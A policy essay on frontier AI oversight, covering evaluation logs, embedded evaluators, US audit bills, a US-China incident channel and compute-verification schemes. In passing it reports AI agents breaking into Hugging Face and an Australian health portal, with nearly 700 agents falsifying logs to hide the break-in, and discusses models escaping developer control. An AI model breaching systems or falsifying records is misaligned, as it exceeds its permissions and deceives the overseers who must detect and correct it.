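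Full logs allow a more thorough check. Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, saves each run's settings, model messages, tool use and scores in a standard file. A second institute could open the file and regrade every answer without access to the model. This would help with cases like the agent that emailed a customer's address to a colleague, where graders disagreed about whether it had leaked data. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, has published a common format called Every Eval Ever for results from different testing programs.

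Logs are riskier to share than scores. Logs from a biology test may contain dangerous instructions, and a rival could train its own model on a long record of another model's reasoning. A developer could reasonably give the regulator the full log and publish only the fields in STREAM.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, including data, computing power, risks and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, which shows that disclosure can decline when it is voluntary. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index covers far more than dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't measure how well model reports would meet STREAM.

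### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A developer's report contains only what the developer chooses to include. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Evaluators could then follow the work as it happened and ask about things missing from the developer's account.

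METR had already done some work of this kind. METR says that for its review of an Anthropic risk report, it received unpublished internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could include in the public version.

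In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Under the terms described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. By contrast, SecureBio, which conducts narrower reviews of biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

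OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same as Anthropic. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these agreements fall short of Altman's promise because OpenAI bases access on what each assessment needs. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside the company for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

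This restriction matters because employees often know where to look. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators with on-site access learn less if staff think that talking to them could get them fired.

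A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because they will spend most of their time trying to keep up with its documents. That is a good reason not to assume a laboratory has no problems just because METR reports none. But six people who can choose what to examine may still deter a company from leaving a serious problem out of its reports, much as a few random inspections could deter false declarations under New START.

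Such arrangements bind only the companies that accept them, and a company can end them. ECO's *A outra metade da “fronteira” da IA* adds that they rely on the developer keeping control of its model. Once a company publishes the weights, nobody can oversee every copy, so an evaluator can influence only the decision to release them.

### Audits in law

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure problems were fixed. NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't say who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

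The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July, would settle some of these questions. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Those with gross revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. The assessor could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model.

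The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does. Theft of weights and loss of control would count even if nobody died or was injured. PolicyRisk explains that the regulator would receive unredacted assessments, which the bill would exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

Other proposals go further in some respects. A Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. OpenAI's blueprint, published in June, would write recent state laws into federal law, strengthen CAISI and then override the states, according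 to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

None of the federal bills has become law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senate talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled by late September. After the Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan began to rework the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors.

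### The Anthropic draft

On 16 October Politico revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and report serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review them regularly. Like the assessors in the FRONTIER Act, these evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk.

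The two bills differ most in how the government could suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend one immediately, and the developer could challenge the order afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. According to Reuters, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

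Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said the draft would protect people less than current law does. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) reports two of his reasons: the judge would have to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer but not the harm to the public from leaving the model in use, and the draft would override state laws such as SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, questioned whether the draft met Anthropic's own condition that a federal law should replace state laws only if it was at least as strong as the company's published framework.

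Critics also objected to the draft's rules for evaluators. Companies could pay evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and the draft set no common licensing standards, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). A company could therefore look for a lenient evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a system for rating and assigning evaluators that Anthropic had proposed in June to prevent this.

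Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on 18 October. He promised to revise the wording on state laws so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut down its models. He said Anthropic was still working on how to stop companies from shopping for evaluators. He explained that the company had taken its thresholds for damage and deaths from California law, but said it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the courts' role, saying the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses it.

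Mowshowitz rejected the last point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone. He also noted that an evaluator the company chose might be the government's only source of information inside the company.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was more positive. He found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the regulator's power to write rules, but better on auditors' access to information. He added that someone serious about safety might still want to limit the emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust after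 its disputes with the Trump administration.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this concern better than the draft does. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. A mistaken suspension would cost a company weeks of revenue, but a model that escaped while lawyers prepared a court application might be impossible to recover.

People arguing about thresholds confused the power to shut down a model with the power to require a report. Mowshowitz complained that the Hugging Face break-in would not have reached 50 deaths or $1 billion, although any reasonable person would want OpenAI to report it. But according to Cimino, the draft separately required a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The threshold for shutting down a model can reasonably be high and the threshold for reporting much lower, because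 an unnecessary report does little harm. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures in its definition of catastrophic risk, so this criticism applies to its emergency orders too.

### Cost, secrecy and staff

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. Critics of regulation such as Sacks often argue that it slows technology and protects established companies. Amodei replied that whether it does depends on the rules, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that disadvantage frontier companies, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

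The cost of resident evaluators is a weak objection for the largest companies. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $10 billion of spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Twenty resident evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, about 0.3% of that. The same expense could ruin a small company, which is why most of these proposals apply only to developers above some level of revenue or spending. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework as $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

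Trade secrets are a more serious problem. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the company removed much of the supporting detail. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good reason to keep details from the public and competitors, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. The EU's code already makes this distinction, and the FRONTIER Act would too.

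Every additional recipient is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained no sensitive information. Evaluators who work on company laptops in company offices don't need to take much away. By contrast, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow the government to collect the weights of several companies' best models, and a single breach could then expose them all. It would usually be safer to test the weights where they are, or to use the privacy-preserving methods that let a government learn a score without seeing the model.

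The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Hatheway points out that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. ECO argues that Brussels can already require outside evaluations but doesn't have the people to carry them out. A House draft from June would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). At $500,000 a person, that would pay for 200 specialists, if CAISI could find them and spent nothing on computing. The FRONTIER Act gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce the job of licensing assessors and writing rules, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the act does little to set up the office that would do this work.

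Private assessors could supply some of the missing staff. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). But assessors who depend on a few large companies for their income have a reason not to offend them. A regulator could reduce this problem by charging every developer a fee and choosing the assessors for them. It would still need enough experts of its own to tell a careful assessment from a poor one.

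## What states have proposed to tell each other about AI

AI developers report to their own governments or to regulators in the markets where they sell. None of the laws requiring these reports obliges a government to share what it learns with a rival. The closest thing to such an exchange is an arrangement the United States and China announced in September 2026. Its published text is only a few sentences long.

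### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in California in 2023. At a formal meeting in Switzerland the next year, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls on chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that China tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

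The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Trade negotiators led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng took over the subject. At a meeting in New York on 20 September, the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026).

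Both governments published the result six days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", sets the next exchange for November, and adds a communication channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, has almost the same wording but calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), President Trump's preferred name for it. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording.

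On 10 November Bessent said the channel would let the United States and China warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but did not say what they were (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). Bessent announced that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes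 that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

### What counts as an incident, or as human involvement

In July the technology analyst Paul Triolo had expected negotiators to start with basic terms such as "frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The September texts define neither that term nor "incident". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* asked several specialists what might trigger a warning. Triolo suggested an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. These answers, and Bessent's remark about national security, give different results for the same events:

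| Event | Unauthorised access in either country (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) | Threat to national security (Bessent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Yes | Probably not | Arguable |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health portal | No, third country | Probably not | Arguable |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital's computers in China | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
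| A thief copies the weights of a frontier model | Only if the thief is an AI agent | Not yet | Probably |

The first two events happened in 2026. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

A hotline can be useful without definitions, since an official who wants to warn the other side can just call. But if Beijing hears nothing for a year, it can't tell whether no American model has caused trouble, a company kept an incident from its government, or an official decided an incident wasn't serious enough to report. With a written threshold, silence would amount to a statement that nothing above the threshold had occurred, and a state that later discovered an unreported incident could call it a breach. The governments would also have to define "promptly", since a week's notice might be acceptable for a stolen model but useless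 for an agent spreading through another country's hospitals.

The military understanding is vaguer still, because Bessent described it in several ways in one interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first wording would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, but the other two probably wouldn't.

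The word "involved" is just as vague. Suppose an officer in one country approves a plan in the morning, and 200 drones then choose their own targets until evening. In another country, an officer has five seconds to accept or reject each target a computer proposes. Both governments could truthfully say that a human was involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither the United States nor China has explained how much participation is enough or how anyone would monitor it.

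Leaders may prefer vague terms, which let both sides announce a success. When the United States and China endorsed "strategic stability" in May, they meant different things by it. Liu calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity" in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. But the phrase doesn't help an official who has to decide at night whether to call Beijing.

### Four designs for exchanging more

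To work out what a fuller exchange might contain, Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and judge how well states could verify each. In their view, states could share knowledge of AI risks today if the sender can tolerate some misuse of it. Bessent's exchange of testing practices is an agreement of this kind. Harack and colleagues rate joint systems to detect and respond to AI emergencies as unverifiable now and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of serious effort. The incident channel is a more limited version of such a system and is also hard to verify, because a state can investigate the warnings it receives but not those another state fails to send.

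For rules on data centres, Harack and colleagues rely on digests and a jointly overseen centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, instead list what the other side needs to know. To check that a declaration is correct, that side has to confirm that developers produced the declared models as claimed and that the models have the required properties, such as a passing score on an agreed test. To check that the declaration is complete, it has to confirm that all the computing in known data centres is accounted for and that no data centre or large collection of chips is hidden.

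They describe six layers of evidence for these tasks:

- security features inside the chips;
- taps on the cables between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance alone, so the others would provide a backup if one failed. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation and the layers were independent, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But a state that can frighten employees into silence weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme, so those two layers are not independent. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get round the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems, whereas the layers that depend on people need little preparation.

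Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would begin by locating the chips. Inspectors could use existing technology to count them, install cameras and make sure they are not moved. Data centres would then practise *compute accounting*, in which each keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others verify parts of it, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a banned training run.

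The newest design comes from *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. In it, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examine how to turn goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and name three complementary ways to verify them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. No inspector can check Xi's goal of keeping AI under human control as it stands, for example. A checkable claim might be that every model that ran in a certain data centre between January and March was on an agreed list and had passed an agreed test. To verify this, inspectors could question staff and read records (oversight), cryptographic evidence could show that the models matched the list (proof), and devices could monitor the data centre (infrastructure). Amodo, which builds verification tools and would benefit if governments adopted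 them, suggests similar claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, but says that companies and governments still have to decide which claims matter most.

| | What a state declares | Who receives it | How others check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Digests of the data and code its data centres use | A jointly overseen data centre, which releases only results | The centre tests the computations against agreed rules |
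| Baker and colleagues | Models, data and code behind large-scale computing, preferably in confidential form | Devices and computers that both sides have vetted | Up to six layers of evidence |
| Scher and Thiergart | Where its chips are and what they did | Inspectors and a mutually trusted data centre | Counts, cameras and repeats of some computations |
| Shih and colleagues | Specific claims derived from shared goals | China and the United States | Oversight, proof and infrastructure |

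### A declaration for one data centre and one training run

Neither government has published a form for such a declaration. The hypothetical one below covers a single data centre for the 90 days from 1 January to 31 March 2029.

| Data centre field | Sample entry | How the other side could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Site and operator | Site 07, with coordinates and company name | Satellite images, a visit |
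| Chips | 20,000 of one type, with serial numbers | Maker's shipping records, a count on site |
| Peak speed | 10^15 FLOP per second per chip | Maker's specifications, a test of a few chips |
| Outside connections | Number and speed of data links | Inspection of the cables |
| Changes since last report | 200 failed chips removed, 200 installed | Matching entries at a repair plant or warehouse |
| Use of chip time | Hours for each kind of work | Power readings, samples of the records |
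| Contact | Office that must answer questions within ten days | A test question |

One training run took place there:

| Training run field | Sample entry | How the other side could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and developer | Run 113, with company name | The same number in every related record |
| Dates and chips | 8 January to 20 March, 4,000 chips at Site 07 | The site's own register |
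| Other sites | None | Registers of other sites, network traffic |
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | A second estimate from the model's size and data |
| Model and data size | 170 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | Examination of the model in a protected environment |
| Starting model | None, trained from scratch | A repeat of the first steps |
| Code, data and weights | A digest of each | Repeats of randomly chosen parts of the run |
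| Tests | Name, set-up and score | A repeat of the test on the same weights |

The two compute estimates agree. Running 4,000 chips at 40% of their peak speed for 72 days gives about 10^25 operations, and the estimate from the model's size and data is 6 × (1.7 × 10^11) × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25. The developer would want to hide several of these entries from competitors, so the state could disclose the site's location and number of chips and commit to the rest with a digest.

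Everything in the second table may be true, yet it describes only a small part of what the data centre could have done in those 90 days:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The declared training run used about 16% of the chips' computing capacity. The other 84% could have trained five more models of the same size, so the other government would ask what else the chips were doing.

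### Accounting for the rest of the capacity

The answer is easier to give in chip-hours than in operations, because a clock can measure an hour but nobody can see how many operations a chip performed in it. The data centre had 20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million chip-hours. Its operator might explain them like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 6.9 | Run 113 |
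| Answering customers' requests | 21.6 | Sampled records, billing |
| Small experiments | 6.0 | Sampled records |
| Repairs and idle time | 4.3 | Power readings, maintenance logs |
| Unexplained | 4.4 | None |
| Total | 43.2 | |

At 40% utilisation, the 4.4 million unexplained chip-hours yield about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, too few to break a limit of 10^25. The data centre could not have reached California's threshold of 10^26 in 90 days even if it had done nothing else, so inspectors enforcing that threshold would need to know little more than the number of chips. But Scher and colleagues want to ban new training runs above 10^24, which would take only 0.7 million chip-hours, or 1.6% of the data centre's time. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the chip-hours, much as inspectors at a plutonium plant have to look for a few kilograms in several tonnes.

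An operator could try to explain the gap by claiming that its engineers used the chips inefficiently. All 20,000 chips might have worked on the declared run for the full 90 days at 6.4% of their peak speed, which also gives 10^25 operations. Inspectors would need a way to show that a competent team would have done much better, or that the chips drew too much power for so little work. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. It requires estimates of how efficiently a given job should run on a given set of machines and how much electricity it should use.

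A state would more naturally disguise training as something else, such as customer requests. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could expose a well-resourced state that did this, though temporary access to the code would help. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the operator commit to detailed records in advance and that checkers then draw some of them at random. If 0.7 million of the 21.6 million customer hours were really training, about 3.2% of those records would be false. A random check of 100 records of equal length would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. A computer could check thousands of records in a day, whereas New START's inspectors could open at most ten missiles a year. The calculation makes the demanding assumption that the checker would recognise a false record, even though a state could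 write training code designed to look like customer service.

### Chips and runs outside the declaration

A register can't reveal a data centre that the state left out of it. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden buildings, because a developer can spread training over many small sites. The method resembles a material balance for plutonium. If manufacturers delivered 1,000,000 chips to a country, and its declarations list 950,000 in use and 20,000 scrapped, then 30,000 are unaccounted for. That is more than the sample data centre contains, but a 3% bookkeeping error would produce the same gap.

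That balance needs honest records from every factory. China is building its own chip industry, which makes the balance harder to establish than if all advanced chips came from Taiwan. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence. Smuggled chips would also be missing from the importing country's records. A treaty would therefore need to provide access to Chinese chip factories and American customs records, and both governments would be reluctant to grant it.

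Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 600 km. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply. If someone extracts the key, a cheap computer near the server can reply for a chip on another continent.

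*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of finding unauthorised AI training and data centres by how much cooperation they require, from national technical means, to methods that need the suspected state's approval, to methods that depend on rules for hardware. Harack and colleagues expect the methods that a state can use alone to reveal the general pattern of another country's investments in computing and power, but not what its computers calculate.

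A developer can hide a training run by splitting it between countries, even if every chip is declared. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations at home and another 6 × 10^24 in a rented data centre in Malaysia. Each site reports a run below 10^25, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25. The parties could prevent this by giving each run a single identifier, as New START did for each missile, and having the developer's home country report the total while each host country reports its share. But Malaysia would not be a party to a treaty between China and the United States, so its share might go unreported.

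The Chinese company might also have a reason to keep quiet that is unrelated to safety. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. If the company truthfully declared the Malaysian site, American officials would learn where to apply the rule next. China is unlikely to share such data unless the United States promises not to use it for export controls, and that promise would be hard to keep because officials could not forget where the chips are.

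### Who could answer a question

If China received the sample declaration and asked about the 4.4 million unexplained chip-hours, the US government might not be able to answer. Bessent's Treasury Department leads the dialogue but doesn't run data centres. The Commerce Department's testing centre sees only what companies agree to show it, and no federal law requires a company to keep such a register. China would have a similar gap, since its filing rules don't cover models that a company uses only for research. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then find technical staff for the channel, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. As of mid-November, neither country had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds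 Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trade negotiators are a defensible choice to start with because, as Fudan University notes, they already have a stable channel and meet often. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule on remote access to chips. A Chinese official who gets a technical question from the Treasury will wonder whether it is about safety or about the next restriction. The question would arouse less suspicion if it came from a separate technical office with limits on how it may use the answers. One model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which passed on missile notifications in a fixed format while Washington and Moscow argued through other channels.

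Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Negotiators will have to decide which channel an officer should use if an AI system causes a military emergency.

### How far the arms-control comparison holds

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and argues that, as long as advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips, preparation could reduce the foreseeable verification problems to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. States would need an affordable way to check hardware without exposing secrets. They should also build an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once leaders want to. The history of nuclear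 treaties supports starting with an incomplete system. The United States and the Soviet Union first relied on satellites, then added an agreed list of weapons in SALT II, and accepted inspections on their own territory for missile limits only in 1987.

Chips suit this approach because, like missiles, they have serial numbers, come from few factories and can be counted. Models are much less like missiles. A missile is in one place at a time, and inspectors can watch a crew destroy it, but a state that deletes a model in front of inspectors may still have a copy on another disk. An inventory of models would therefore be less informative than an inventory of warheads, which is a good reason to account for the chips' time instead.

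Data centres also do mostly civilian work, so the register for Site 07, unlike a declaration about a missile silo, would reveal how much business its operator does and how much it spends on research. An operator can also switch 4,000 chips from customer requests to training in minutes, and satellites would not detect the change. When Russia stopped sending data in 2023, the United States could still count launchers from space and roughly estimate the number of warheads. A country that lost access to its rival's registers would still see buildings and power lines, but it would have little idea whether the computers inside were training a new model or handling customer requests.

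American and Soviet officials declared weapons that their own governments owned, but a declaration about AI would also have to rely largely on what private companies tell their governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, and an AI declaration would involve self-reporting twice, first by the company to its government and then by that government to its rival.

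Baker and colleagues caution that, under any design, even perfect verification that a model stayed below a limit on compute or test scores doesn't show that the limit makes anyone safer. Arms controllers faced this problem too, but a warhead counted in 2011 was about as destructive in 2026, whereas the same amount of compute trains a more capable model each year.

### Why a leader might refuse

In September, Trump objected to sharing. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he put the American lead over China at one to two years. Scher and Thiergart favour preparing for agreements but accept part of this argument. They say that if export controls and very strong security for model weights preserved that lead, the United States could control the most advanced AI through domestic law and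 might not need China's cooperation, at least in the short term.

The country that is behind has its own reason to refuse a limit on training, which could lock in its disadvantage. Sullivan says China suspects such a trap. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. A country has little reason to accept a limit if it expects to catch up soon. The first American and Soviet limits on missile launchers came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in ICBM launchers.

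These arguments make a strong case against limiting training but a weak one against sharing warnings. A one-year lead doesn't protect American hospitals from an AI agent that runs out of control, whether the agent is Chinese or American. Bessent himself says the AI-based attacks he sees come from Chinese models. If he is right, the United States would gain more from prompt Chinese warnings than it would lose by admitting its own accidents.

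The United States may also lose its lead, or its leaders may decide to slow down while it is still ahead. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Preparing these measures would not commit either side to a limit. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort, so governments that start only once they want a limit would have to wait that long before they could check compliance.
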